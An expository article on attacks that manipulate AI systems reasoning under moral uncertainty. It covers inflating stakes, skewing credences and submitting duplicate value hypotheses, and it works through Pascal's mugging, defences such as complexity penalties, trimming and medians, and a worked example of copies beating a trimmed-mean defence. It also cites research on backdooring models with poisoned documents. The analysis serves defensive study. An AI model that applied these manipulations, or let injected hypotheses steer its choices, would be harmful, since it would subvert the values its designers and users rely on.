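# Adversarial injection of extreme or duplicated value hypotheses into AI systems that are uncertain about values

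## How an AI system decides when it is uncertain about values, and where an attacker can enter

Adversarial injection of value hypotheses is an attack on AI systems that weigh several accounts of what is good or right before they act. A value hypothesis is one such account, for example a moral theory or a reward function (a formula that scores what a machine does), and it gives a score to each action open to the system. A system that holds several hypotheses gives each a credence, a share of belief between 0 and 1, and combines their scores, weighted by credence, to choose an action. An attacker who can add hypotheses, copy them, inflate the stakes they assign or tamper with the evidence behind their credences can change the decision without changing the program that makes it.

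As far as published work shows, nobody has carried out such an attack on a system with an explicit list of moral theories. The evidence consists of thought experiments, formal results and attacks on related systems, mostly on learned reward models and training data.

### Why a designer would build in uncertainty

The simplest reason to make an AI system uncertain about values is that people disagree about them. Utilitarianism, which ranks actions by the well-being they produce, permits a lie that saves a life, but a strict rule against lying forbids it. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* that neither philosophers nor the public have settled such disputes. A machine built on a single theory will therefore act on a contested one. They trained simulated agents on versions of the trolley problem, in which saving several people means harming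 one, and found that splitting belief across theories can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from committing to one.

Another argument for modelling uncertainty about values is that it helps keep an AI system under human control. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) study an assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to serve a human whose preferences it has to learn. The robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to the human, who may switch it off. They prove that the robot always stays under supervision if the human is perfectly rational. If the human makes mistakes, the robot stays under supervision only if it explicitly models its own uncertainty about what the human wants. Intuitively, a robot with one confident estimate has little to gain from consulting someone it expects to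 make mistakes.

Value uncertainty is partly a safety feature, but it also gives an outsider credences to shift, which a system with one fixed value function does not have.

This concern is no longer limited to toy models. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build houses in a Minecraft-like world without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person has in mind. The assistant infers the goal from what the person builds and breaks, and plans under the uncertainty that remains. In tests with a simulated human, it reduced the human's building actions from about 200 to 158.

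### The rule for deciding

The standard vocabulary comes from moral philosophy. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) describes a decision-maker who has some credence in each of a set of moral theories. Each theory assesses the options by their choiceworthiness, which is the strength of the reasons for choosing them. Where a theory can put numbers on this, choiceworthiness is the score it gives an action. The stakes of a hypothesis are the size of the differences between its scores. Its prior is the decision-maker's credence in it before considering the current evidence.

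The default rule that MacAskill and colleagues defend is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, or MEC. For each action a, the system computes

EC(a) = Σ c_i v_i(a)

where c_i is the credence in hypothesis i, v_i(a) is the score that hypothesis gives to a, and the sum runs over all the hypotheses. It then picks the action with the highest total. This is ordinary expected-value reasoning with moral theories in the place of states of the world. One might object that moral truths, if there are any, hold necessarily, so that it makes no sense to give them probabilities. MacAskill and colleagues answer with arithmetic. The thousandth decimal digit of π is also fixed, yet somebody who has not worked it out should pay up to ten cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the digit is 7.

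One of their cases shows the rule at work. Susan has three options in a medical decision, and she is evenly split between the view that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value (N) and the view that it has significant value (V). The book gives only verbal verdicts. Let a permissible option score 0, a slightly wrong one −1 and an extremely wrong one −100:

| Option | Score under N (credence 0.5) | Score under V (credence 0.5) | Expected choiceworthiness |
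|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −100 | −50 |
| B | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | −100 | 0 | −50 |

MEC selects B, which is only slightly wrong on both views. A rule that followed the most likely theory could never choose B. The calculation assumes that a point under N is worth the same as a point under V, and MacAskill and colleagues recommend plain MEC only where such comparisons make sense.

### Explicit and implicit uncertainty

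A system has explicit value uncertainty when somebody could print out its hypotheses and their credences. Ecoffet and Lehman's agents have this kind of uncertainty, as does the design in *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026), where a theory's credence represents the proportion of people who endorse it. If half a population favours judging actions by rules and half by consequences, each theory gets a credence of 0.5.

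Most current language models represent uncertainty about values more loosely. They are usually trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, and the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is a single function, so disagreement among the people making the comparisons only blurs its scores. Benavoli and colleagues add that annotators usually have to pick a winner even between answers they find incomparable, so someone who wavers for good reason appears to be making errors. According to Laidlaw and colleagues, the method also gives a model no incentive to stay uncertain about a user's goals, because it rewards an immediate, well-rated reply over a clarifying question.

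Developers can describe in words the moral uncertainty they want a model to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) reject a fixed ethical framework and ask for "calibrated uncertainty across ethical and metaethical positions". The passage assigns no numbers to the positions, and any uncertainty that results is a disposition the model learned from text.

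Some evidence suggests that such dispositions are mixed. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had three models reason through moral questions in four steps, and used another model to score each step against five ethical frameworks. The dominant framework changed at 55.4 to 57.7 percent of the transitions between steps, and only 16.4 to 17.8 percent of the reasoning traces kept to one framework throughout. These results are weaker evidence of value uncertainty than they appear, because a model can switch between frameworks without weighing them, and the third step of the prompt asked for multiple perspectives. The unstable traces were also 1.29 times as susceptible to persuasive attacks, which is more relevant to an attacker.

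If a system keeps an explicit list of value hypotheses, an attacker can try to add one. A reward model or a language model has no such list, so an attacker has to influence the comparisons or documents it learns from.

### Three points of entry

MEC uses hypotheses, scores and credences, and an outsider may be able to influence any of them. Susan's table shows how this could happen if a machine made her decision.

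An attacker can enter by inflating the stakes. If every score under V is multiplied by 1,000 and the credences stay at one half, option B drops to −500.5, C stays at −50, and the machine chooses C, even though V is no more believable than before. Ecoffet and Lehman describe the same sensitivity as a problem of units. If one theory counts in "utils" and another in "micro-utils", the theory with the smaller unit gets undue weight. They treat this as a calibration error, but an attacker could produce it on purpose. In the extreme, a hypothesis of very low credence controls the decision because its stakes are so large. Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023) call this fanaticism in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*.

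An attacker can also target the evidence behind the credences. With the original scores, C overtakes B once the credence in V passes 0.99. How hard that is to achieve depends on where the credences come from. Ecoffet and Lehman let the designer set them or take them from a survey of stakeholders, which an attacker could skew by posing as many respondents. Szabo and Modgil let circumstances adjust the credences during operation. In their example, a robot short of computing time sharply discounts its utilitarian evaluation of one action because it cannot predict the consequences reliably. Szabo and Modgil don't consider an attacker, but a false report about the robot's circumstances would presumably shift its moral weights too.

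An attacker may also change the list of hypotheses, by adding a new one or entering an existing one again. If the system gives every entry equal weight and V appears 100 times, N is left with a credence of 1/101. Option C then scores about −0.99 and B scores −1, so the system chooses C. Any of these manoeuvres is called injection, or prior hacking when it works through the credences that a system holds before it sees evidence.

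The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides from NIST list the capabilities as control of the training set, control of the model, control of the source code, and access to send queries. This section assumes an attacker with at most partial control of the inputs, since one who could rewrite the program would not need to inject anything. The attacker can submit hypotheses, claims about stakes, judgments or documents through channels the system already reads, and may know roughly how it combines them. They cannot change the code, the decision rule or the stored parameters, or delete what others have contributed.

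A tiny share of the training data can be enough to affect a system that learns from billions of words. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 malicious documents compromised models of 600 million and 13 billion parameters to a similar degree, although the larger model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data. The paper concerns backdoors, which are hidden behaviours planted in a model, so it leaves open whether the same number of documents could shift a model's values.

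### When copies add weight

An attacker can also add copies of a value hypothesis already on the system's list, even though a duplicate brings no new idea or evidence. Whether this works depends on how the system assigns priors. If every entry on the list gets the same prior, each copy increases the hypothesis's share of the total credence. If the system instead gives the hypothesis one credence and divides it among the copies, ten copies with a tenth of that credence each will together contribute exactly what the original did to the sum used in maximizing expected choiceworthiness (MEC).

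Evidence does not remove the difference. Take two hypotheses, A and B, and a human judgment that bears on them. Their likelihoods, meaning the probabilities they gave to that judgment beforehand, are 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. With one entry each and equal priors, B ends with a credence of 0.1. With n copies of B on the list and equal weight per entry, the combined posterior of the copies is

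0.1n / (0.9 + 0.1n) = n / (n + 9)

which is 0.5 for nine copies and 0.9 for 81. The judgment favoured A by nine to one in every case. If the system instead divides a single prior of 0.5 among the copies, B's total after the judgment is 0.1 however many there are.

More evidence cannot tell B from its copies, since they all gave the same probability to everything that happens. Their likelihoods are equal at each step and their relative credences never move. It can still tell the whole group from A. The copies multiply B's odds by n once, at the start, while each further independent judgment of the same strength divides those odds by nine:

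| Copies of B | Credence in B before evidence | After one judgment | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 81 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

To stay level with A after ten such judgments, the attacker would need about 3.5 billion copies. Copying is therefore a poor attack when honest evidence is plentiful and discriminates between hypotheses, but evidence about values is often scarce and discriminates poorly. An attacker can also write a hypothesis that agrees with A on every case anyone has judged and differs only in some untested situation. More evidence of the existing kind will not lower the probability of that hypothesis's copies relative to A.

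The same effect occurs when statisticians average the forecasts of several models, where near duplicates can appear without an attacker. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* (2017) gives an example in which the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4, and eight candidate models have means of 1 through 8. Adding a second copy of the model with mean 4 effectively doubles its prior weight. As more copies are added, Bayesian averaging gives that model more weight and forecasts worse. Prior weight can also grow much faster than the number of copies. In *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* (2018), the duplicates are explanatory variables in a regression, and every combination of variables counts as a separate model. If all models have equal prior weight, ten copies of one variable make the prior probability of including at least one of them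 greater than 99.9 percent.

One remedy for duplicated models is stacking, which chooses the weights that make the combined forecast do best on data not used to fit the models. *Bayesian Aggregation* (2019) describes it as "immune to model duplication". Stacking is poorly suited to values because it needs outcomes to score forecasts against. The nearest thing to an outcome for a value hypothesis is a human judgment, which the attacker may also have supplied.

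Dividing the credence among similar hypotheses carries over better. *Scalable Bayesian model averaging through local information propagation* (2014) gives each cluster of redundant variables the same total prior, which the members share. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports a version that spreads the prior evenly over theories, with each theory treated as a neighbourhood of similar models. This solves the problem for exact copies, but a competent attacker would send hypotheses that are similar rather than identical. For variables that are only similar, *The Median Probability Model and Correlated Variables* finds the right recommendation "far less clear".

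### Four defences

A complexity penalty gives a lower prior to hypotheses that take more information to state, so an elaborate one starts with little credence. A cap on influence limits how far any one hypothesis or source can move the decision, regardless of the stakes attached to it. Similarity discounting makes near duplicates share one weight, as dilution priors do for regression models. A provenance check verifies who or what a hypothesis, judgment or document came from before the system counts it.

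## Pascal's mugging: a stranger supplies the stakes

Made-up hypotheses tend to be elaborate, so a complexity penalty seems a natural defense against an attacker who invents them. *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007) presents the best-known objection to this defense. A stranger demands five dollars and claims that our world is a computer simulation. If refused, the stranger threatens to use powers from outside it to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people. Each extra arrow in this notation repeats the operation before it, so 3^3 is 27, 3^^3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3^^^3 is a tower of that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is too large for any useful comparison. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but a decision-maker who multiplies even a minute probability by 3^^^^3 deaths gets a result that outweighs everything else on Earth, and so pays.

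The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven justifies religious belief however unlikely God's existence is. A standard reply is that the possible gods cancel out, since one of them might admit only atheists. Yudkowsky made the stakes finite, so opposing possibilities are not guaranteed to cancel. He was mainly worried about AI systems. A person would dismiss the stranger, but a system that weighs hypotheses strictly by their simplicity would multiply the stakes by their probability and act on the result.

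Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, retold the story as a dialogue with smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him many times over. Pascal resists at first because he thinks a large repayment is less likely than a small one. He gives perhaps a 1-in-1,000 chance of getting 100 livres back and a much lower chance of getting 20,000. The mugger then claims magical powers and asks how likely it is that he has them and will keep any promise, however extravagant. Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is nearly 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

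From a security point of view, Pascal's mistake is to tell the mugger his credence before the mugger names the prize, and to keep that credence the same however large the prize is. An attacker who can query an AI system, or guess its credences, can likewise choose stakes large enough to outweigh a low credence.

In the moral version, the stranger claims no magical powers and instead submits a theory that scores the action the stranger wants at 10^40 and every alternative at 0. Magical powers can be tested, but no ordinary test can check whether one act has immense moral weight, so the system has little except its prior to set against the claim. MacAskill and colleagues would object that a bare number means nothing until somebody shows how the theory's points compare with those of other theories, but the stranger can state the claim in units the system already uses, such as lives. A designer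 could also rescale all theories to a common range, but this creates other problems.

### Simplicity against stakes

The usual complexity penalty gives a weight of 2^−K to a hypothesis that takes K bits to describe, so each extra bit halves the weight. Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every computable hypothesis, uses this prior. The penalty looks severe, since twenty extra bits make a hypothesis about a million times less probable, and offsetting that takes evidence favouring the hypothesis by about a million to one.

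Suppose the stranger's theory takes 100 more bits to describe than an ordinary theory whose stakes are 1. Its weight relative to the ordinary theory is then 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. If its stakes are 10^40, it counts about 8 × 10^9 (eight billion) times as much as the ordinary theory in the MEC sum.

One could reply that 100 bits is too few. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky (2013) accepts this kind of reply for moderately large numbers. A full description of the stranger's home universe, including its physics and the stranger's motives, might well take more than 332 bits, and a penalty of that size is enough to cancel a promise to save 10^100 lives. Yudkowsky would turn down Bostrom's mugger on similar grounds. But inflating a moral theory takes fewer bits than inflating a story about the universe. The attacker can add a multiplier to a theory the system already holds, and the extra bits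 then encode little more than the number.

| Asserted stakes | Bits to write the number, at 8 per character | Bits of penalty that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^18 | 40 | 60 |
| 10^40 | 40 | 133 |
| 10^100 | 48 | 332 |
| 10^400 | 48 | 1,329 |
| 10^(10^100) | 88 | about 3.3 × 10^100 |

In his first post, Yudkowsky considers penalising hypotheses for the computing time and memory they require, as well as for their length. That would block threats that involve simulating vast numbers of people, but it would also favour the view that the galaxies are tiny lights on a painted backdrop, which takes much less computation than real galaxies. It would do nothing about a large multiplier in a moral theory, since using a large number takes almost no computation.

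Relying on opposite theories to cancel out is also unsafe. Every theory that gives an action 10^40 points has an opposite that gives it −10^40, and with equal credences the two add up to zero. But if one is more credible by one part in a billion, the remainder is still about 8, enough to outweigh the ordinary theory. The stranger's testimony could easily create a difference that large.

### Copies under the same penalty

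Against copying, the complexity penalty works well. The system has to write its hypotheses in a prefix-free code, meaning one in which no complete description is the beginning of another. The weights of all the descriptions in such a code add up to at most 1, a result known as Kraft's inequality. Now take a hypothesis with a K-bit description, and let an attacker submit numbered variants, each made of those K bits followed by a number n that takes ℓ(n) more. Their combined weight is

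Σ 2^−(K + ℓ(n)) = 2^−K × Σ 2^−ℓ(n) ≤ 2^−K

because the numbers are in a prefix-free code too. If the code for them runs 0, 10, 110 and so on, the first variant gets half the original weight, the second a quarter and the third an eighth. A million variants together still weigh less than 2^−K. The original cannot keep its full weight beside them, because its description would then be the beginning of theirs, so it becomes one of the variants. The 81 copies that raised the credence in B to 0.99 under equal weighting would gain the attacker nothing here.

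The bound also covers near copies that differ only in some untested situation, as long as the system encodes each one as the original plus an amendment. An attacker can avoid the bound by rewriting the theory from scratch, because the new text begins differently and has its own weight.

Copies can still do damage if their stakes differ. Let variant n have weight 2^−K × 2^−n and stakes of 4^n. The weights add up to at most 2^−K, but each variant contributes twice as much to the MEC sum as the one before, so the total grows without limit. *Pascal's Muggle* presents this failure to converge as the general problem behind the story, because it arises even without a mugger.

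### Letting credence fall as stakes rise

Pascal was safe as long as he lowered his credence with each larger promise. The economist Robin Hanson suggested a principled way to do this, which Yudkowsky calls a leverage penalty. Very few people can ever decide the fate of X others, so a randomly chosen agent has at most about a 100/X chance of being one of them. Credence then falls as fast as the stakes rise, so the mugger gains nothing by promising more.

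The penalty causes a problem when the stranger offers proof. Suppose the sky splits open and the stranger's image appears in the gap. If the stranger promised to save a googolplex of lives, or 10^(10^100), the prior is so low that overcoming it would take on the order of 10^100 bits of evidence, far more than anyone's senses can deliver. Someone who applies the penalty strictly must also reject a simple, well-confirmed theory of physics if it implies that we could have a googolplex of descendants.

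Yudkowsky proposed a partial solution. Evidence that favours the stranger by a billion to one multiplies the tiny credence by a billion, raising the expected benefit to about a billion lives. The agent then pays while still believing that the stranger is lying. The weight of a claim therefore depends on the evidence for it rather than on the number of lives the stranger says are at stake. This helps a system under attack, although an attacker who can fake the evidence can still exploit it.

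The leverage penalty also needs a complexity penalty alongside it. If an offer to save N lives gets a credence of exactly 1/N, each offer has an expected value of one life, so an attacker can gain a thousand lives' worth of influence by making a thousand different offers. Yudkowsky proposed using both penalties together and described the problem as still "wide-open".

Hanson's reasoning probably doesn't carry over to moral theories. It relies on the fact that few people can be in a position to affect many others. A theory on which one broken promise is 10^40 times worse than a death doesn't require anyone to be in such a position, so the reasoning gives no grounds for doubting it. A designer could still make credence fall as stakes rise, but that rule would cap a theory's influence without an argument from probability to justify it.

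### Bounding value and ignoring small chances

The crudest cap limits value itself. If no score can exceed 1,000, a theory with a credence of 8 × 10^−31 changes the total by less than 10^−27, whatever number the stranger writes down.

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows a drawback of such a limit. You are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, then for one worth 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of getting it by only 0.1 percent. You make 50,000 swaps and die that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

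The whole series of trades looks mad, even though each trade looks good. Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory for ranking gambles has one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory ranks some long shot above any sure thing, however good the sure thing and however long the odds. On a timid theory, there is a point at which no increase in the prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. On a theory that is neither reckless nor timid, A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. For someone who maximises expected value, being timid is the same as holding that value has an upper limit.

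Timidity has strange results even when no probabilities are tiny. Suppose 10^10 years of happy life come very close to the limit, and a timid agent must choose between two bets on a fair coin. One pays 10^10 happy years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The other pays 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The agent picks the first, because the extra second of misery outweighs 70 orders of magnitude more happy life. Timid rankings can also depend on what happened long ago in remote galaxies, since that affects how close the world already is to the limit. An attacker might be able to exploit this dependence by convincing a system that the world is already near the limit. Ordinary benefits would then count for almost nothing, and an unlikely story in which things were secretly bad could decide what the system did.

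Another defence is to ignore any possibility whose probability falls below a threshold, which goes back to a letter by Nicolaus Bernoulli in 1714. Beckstead and Thomas call the usual version "fatally flawed" because it depends on how finely one divides the possibilities. An even chance of ten happy years is well above any sensible threshold, but if each slightly different way of spending those years counts separately, every one of them may fall below it. A threshold for value hypotheses has the same weakness. If a system splits a theory's credence among near duplicates and then drops every hypothesis below 0.001, an attacker can eliminate a theory held at 0.5 by submitting a thousand variants of it. To prevent this, the system would have to group the variants before applying the threshold.

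Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting a gamble's extreme best and worst tails, using them only to break ties. The agent's choices still depend too much on where the probability threshold is set. If it is 0.00001, the agent ignores a prize at that probability but will give up any sure thing for a large enough prize at 0.000011. An attacker who knows the threshold only has to raise a hypothesis's probability just above it.

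A more basic difficulty is that a small change in probability can matter even when no outcome is improbable. Tarsney's *Against Anti-Fanaticism* (2023) compares a sure gain of 1 with a slight increase in the chance of a large gain that is already about as likely as not. If the prize is 1,000, raising its probability from 0.499 to 0.501 is worth 2 in expectation, which beats the sure gain, and tail discounting has no tiny probability to ignore. Tarsney argues that neither bounded value nor tail discounting reliably prevents fanatical choices of this kind, and that most practical cases are of this kind. A careful mugger would use such cases, as in Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), where the mugger asks for a pint in a pub and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future, and the minute effect an everyday act might have on it, rather than claiming magical powers.

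### The case for accepting long shots

Some philosophers think the long shot is better. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism* (2022), asks whether to spend $2,000 on bednets that will certainly save one life, or on speculative physics with a tiny chance of enabling infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Most people strongly reject the second option, but Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are poor guides. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of being a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-a-million chance. Rejecting fanaticism also means turning down attractive trades like the devil's, and letting events in ancient Egypt affect which option is better today. In some cases it means refusing to rank two options the way one already knows one would after learning more.

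Recklessness has consequences that are just as awkward. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless agent who accepts some weak further assumptions will prefer any chance of an infinite payoff to any finite good. A mugger facing such an agent can simply promise an infinite payoff, without working out how large a finite one would need to be. Tarsney concludes that people who dislike fanaticism should allow for gaps in preferences, so that in some cases an agent prefers neither the sure thing nor the long shot. This doesn't settle what a machine should do when it has to choose between them.

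Even a committed fanatic has a reason to treat muggers differently from physicists. A mugger chooses a claim because the target will act on it, whereas the odds that the physics works do not depend on whether anyone profits from the donor's belief. Since a liar would say the same thing, the mugger's claim is very weak evidence. A commenter on Yudkowsky's first post wrote that anyone could control a fanatical agent "just by making a few unfounded assertions involving big enough numbers".

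How much this helps depends on where a system gets its hypotheses. If it considers only those on a list, a provenance check can block the attack by keeping the stranger's theory off the list. A system built like Solomonoff induction already includes every computable hypothesis, so the stranger adds no new one. Discounting the testimony then removes one source of imbalance between theories with huge opposing stakes, but any other imbalance still determines what the system does.

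### Uncertainty about the bound itself

A designer might accept the costs of bounded value and still not get its protection. People disagree about whether value has a limit, so a system that is uncertain about values would presumably give some credence to each view. Beckstead and Thomas argue that this brings recklessness back. Suppose each theory ranks gambles by the expected value of its own utility function u_i, the system does the same with a function u, and the system never goes against a preference that all its theories share. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that

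u = α_1 u_1 + α_2 u_2 + … + α_n u_n

with every weight α_i greater than zero. If just one of the theories has no upper limit, then u has none either, except in unusual cases where theories cancel each other out. The system is therefore reckless, however small that theory's weight. The proof does not assume that anyone can compare points across theories, so the objection to the stranger's bare number does not affect it. For an attacker, it means that one unbounded theory with any credence at all is enough.

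*Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) makes a similar case with a choice of three deals. You think value is equally likely to be bounded or unbounded. Deal A pays 50,000 units of value if value is bounded, and deal B pays 10 billion units if it is unbounded. Deal C gives a one-in-10^100 chance of infinite value if it is unbounded. B seems better than A, and a fanatic about unbounded value must rank C above B, so C beats A. This argument relies heavily on comparing value across theories. The commenter Michael O'Connor objected that value is not a countable quantity like apples, and that the deals assume a scale shared by both views. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the argument only requires some outcome under one view to be clearly better than some outcome under the other. That assumption is weaker, but someone who thinks the views are incomparable will reject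 it too.

Beckstead and Thomas point out that one can avoid their conclusion by not using expected utility to handle moral uncertainty. A system could, for instance, follow only the theory it finds most credible, and the stranger's theory would then have no effect. But the system would also lose compromises like the one in Susan's case.

A designer can instead put the limit into the decision rule and cap the score each theory gives an outcome before adding the scores up. An attacker who can only submit theories cannot remove that cap, but the system will sometimes choose an option that all of its theories consider worse. Suppose they agree that an even chance of saving ten lives is better than saving four for certain, and the cap is five. Saving ten lives then scores only 5, so the gamble scores 2.5. Saving four for certain scores 4, so the system chooses that.

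## A firefighting robot dominated by a theory it holds at one percent

Capping scores is only one way to change how a system combines its theories. Szabo and colleagues compare four rules for combining them, using the example of a small firefighting robot called FROBO. The robot has reached a smoke-filled hallway in a burning building about five minutes ahead of the human firefighters, and it has time for only one of two rooms. Through an open door on the right, it detects a collapsed person who will die unless the robot holds back the flames. Four people live behind the closed door on the left, and the robot estimates a 50 percent chance that they are at home.

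FROBO divides its credence between two moral theories. Its version of utilitarianism ranks the rooms by the expected number of lives saved, so it favours the left room (two lives) over the right (one). Its version of deontology, a theory of duties, favours the right room because it includes a very strong duty to save anyone the robot finds in immediate danger. Nearly everyone the robot answers to is a utilitarian, so its credence in deontology is only 0.01.

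| Option | Score under utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Score under deontology (credence 0.01) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes to the right. The two rooms differ by one point under utilitarianism and by 9,000 under deontology, so deontology would determine the choice at any credence above 1 in 9,001.

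Szabo and colleagues argue that real moral views differ as much as these scores do, though the scores may look rigged. International law forbids torture whatever the consequences, and utilitarians who count the distant future can also conclude that the stakes are enormous.

### A definition that describes an injection

Philosophers had long complained that MEC is fanatical without saying exactly what that means. The definition that Szabo and colleagues propose starts with the idea of a dominant set of theories. Let f be the ranking of actions that a rule produces from a set of theories, with their credences rescaled to add up to 1. A set D dominates the remaining theories R if

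f(D and R together) = f(D) ≠ f(R)

In other words, the full set gives the same ranking as D alone, although R alone would give a different one. For a k between 0 and 0.5, a rule is k-fanatical if, for any existing theories and any set of actions, there are further theories with a total credence of at most k that would dominate if added. A rule that is k-fanatical for every such k, however small, is called Pascalian.

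Szabo and colleagues worry that a society will not trust machines that disregard what most of its members believe, and they do not have an attacker in mind. But their definition describes an injection attack very closely if R is the designer's theories, D is the attacker's, and k is the credence the attacker can obtain. Their theorems therefore prove a vulnerability in a formal model.

MEC is Pascalian. To prove it, let s be the largest expected score, ignoring its sign, that the existing theories give to any action. Now add one theory with credence c, and number the actions from 1 upwards in the order that the new theory ranks them, worst first. The new theory gives action i the score

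i × (2s + 1) / c

Dividing the new theory's scores by its credence c cancels out that credence, so each step up the theory's ranking adds 2s + 1 points to an action's expected total. The existing theories can't separate two actions by more than 2s, so they can't reverse that ranking. If FROBO starts with utilitarianism alone, s is 2, and a new theory with credence 0.01 scores the left room at 500 and the right at 1,000. The expected totals are 4.01 for the left room and 8.02 for the right, so the robot goes right.

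The proof works for any order that does not put the current favourite on top, so an attacker could dictate the whole ranking. They would not need to know the existing scores exactly, because a generous guess at s is enough.

### Worst cases, trimmed means and medians

Maximin is a cautious rule that finds the worst score any theory gives each action and picks the action whose worst score is highest. It is also Pascalian, because it ignores credence. If FROBO holds only utilitarianism, the worst scores are −1 for the left room and −2 for the right, so it goes left. If someone adds a theory that scores the left room at −4 and the right at −3, those become the worst scores and the robot goes right. (The published proof builds its added theory around the wrong action, but a theory like this one fixes the proof.) Limiting the gap between a theory's scores would not have kept the robot from switching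 rooms, because the new theory's scores differ by only one point. An optimistic theory with scores of 1,000 and 2,000 would have no effect, because neither would be the worst score for its room.

The k-trimmed mean is MEC with the extremes removed. For each action, the system ranks the theories from lowest to highest score. It drops theories from the bottom for as long as their combined credence is at most k, does the same from the top, and adds up the credence-weighted scores of the rest. With k = 0.10, FROBO drops deontology when scoring each door and goes left.

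Szabo and colleagues prove that this rule is fanatical at every level above k but at none up to k. When one existing theory holds all the original credence, new theories with a combined credence of at most k always lie above or below it, so the rule trims them. A single theory with more than k has too much credence to be trimmed. The rule then adds up scores as MEC does, and large enough stakes will dominate.

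The weighted median is the limiting case of trimming. An action's median is the score for which no more than half of the credence is on theories that score the action lower and no more than half is on theories that score it higher. FROBO's medians are the utilitarian scores, −1 and −2, so it goes left. More generally, if one theory has more than half of the credence, its score is the median for every action, whatever the other theories' scores are. The median is therefore not k-fanatical for any k below 0.5.

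This theorem offers less protection than it seems to. A rule is k-fanatical only if *every* existing set of theories is open to takeover, so one resistant set is enough to show that a rule isn't k-fanatical. The proof uses a set containing one theory, and a system with closely divided credences can still be vulnerable. Szabo and colleagues describe an evenly split robot whose choice depends on a third theory with credence 0.01, and they consider this a reasonable way to break a tie.

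An injected theory can also overturn a narrow majority without assigning extreme scores. Suppose FROBO has a credence of 0.504 in utilitarianism and 0.496 in a mild deontology that swaps utilitarianism's scores, giving −2 to the left room and −1 to the right. Under the median rule, the robot goes left. Now add a theory with credence 0.01 that scores the left room at −3 and the right at 0. The credence in utilitarianism falls to 0.499, the medians become −2 for left and −1 for right, and the robot goes right.

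A designer would want a guarantee about the theories the system already holds. With the median, a theory that starts with credence c is guaranteed to keep determining the choice as long as c(1 − k) stays above one half, where k is the total credence of the injected theories. If c is 0.99, the guarantee holds against almost any injected minority, but if c is 0.6, it fails once k reaches one sixth.

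### Twelve copies against a ten percent trim

The trimmed mean stops an attacker whose theory has high stakes and little credence, but the attacker can gain credence by submitting copies of the theory. Suppose the system gives each newly submitted theory a credence of 0.01 and reduces the older credences to make room. The attacker submits copies of FROBO's deontology, with its original scores, to a robot that otherwise holds only utilitarianism and trims at k = 0.10.

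| Copies | Injected credence | Credence that survives the trim | Total for left | Total for right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 | −0.99 | −1.98 | Left |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | −0.90 | −1.80 | Left |
| 11 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −100.89 | −11.78 | Right |
| 12 | 0.12 | 0.02 | −200.88 | −21.76 | Right |

With twelve copies, the trim removes ten and leaves two. Utilitarianism, now at a credence of 0.88, adds 0.88 points in favour of the left room to the weighted sum. The two remaining copies have a combined credence of 0.02, so they outweigh it if their scores for the two rooms differ by more than 44 points. Here the scores differ by 9,000.

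A designer might cap scores between −10 and 10, so that no theory can separate two actions by more than 20 points. Under plain MEC, this cap defeats a single injected theory, which contributes at most 0.2 against 0.99. Five copies contribute 1.00 against 0.95 and win. With both the trim and the cap, the attacker needs fifteen copies, of which five survive and contribute 1.00 against 0.85.

If injected theories have a total credence of c and no theory can score two actions more than R points apart, the injected theories can shift the gap between those actions by at most cR. The decision is safe under MEC if the other theories, with their credences reduced to make room for the injected ones, still put the best action ahead by more than cR. Limiting R therefore protects the system only if c is limited too. The cap on R must also be small relative to the gaps between actions in everyday decisions.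 If scores can range from −100 to 100, a single theory held at one percent could contribute a gap of 2, enough to send FROBO to the right without any copies.

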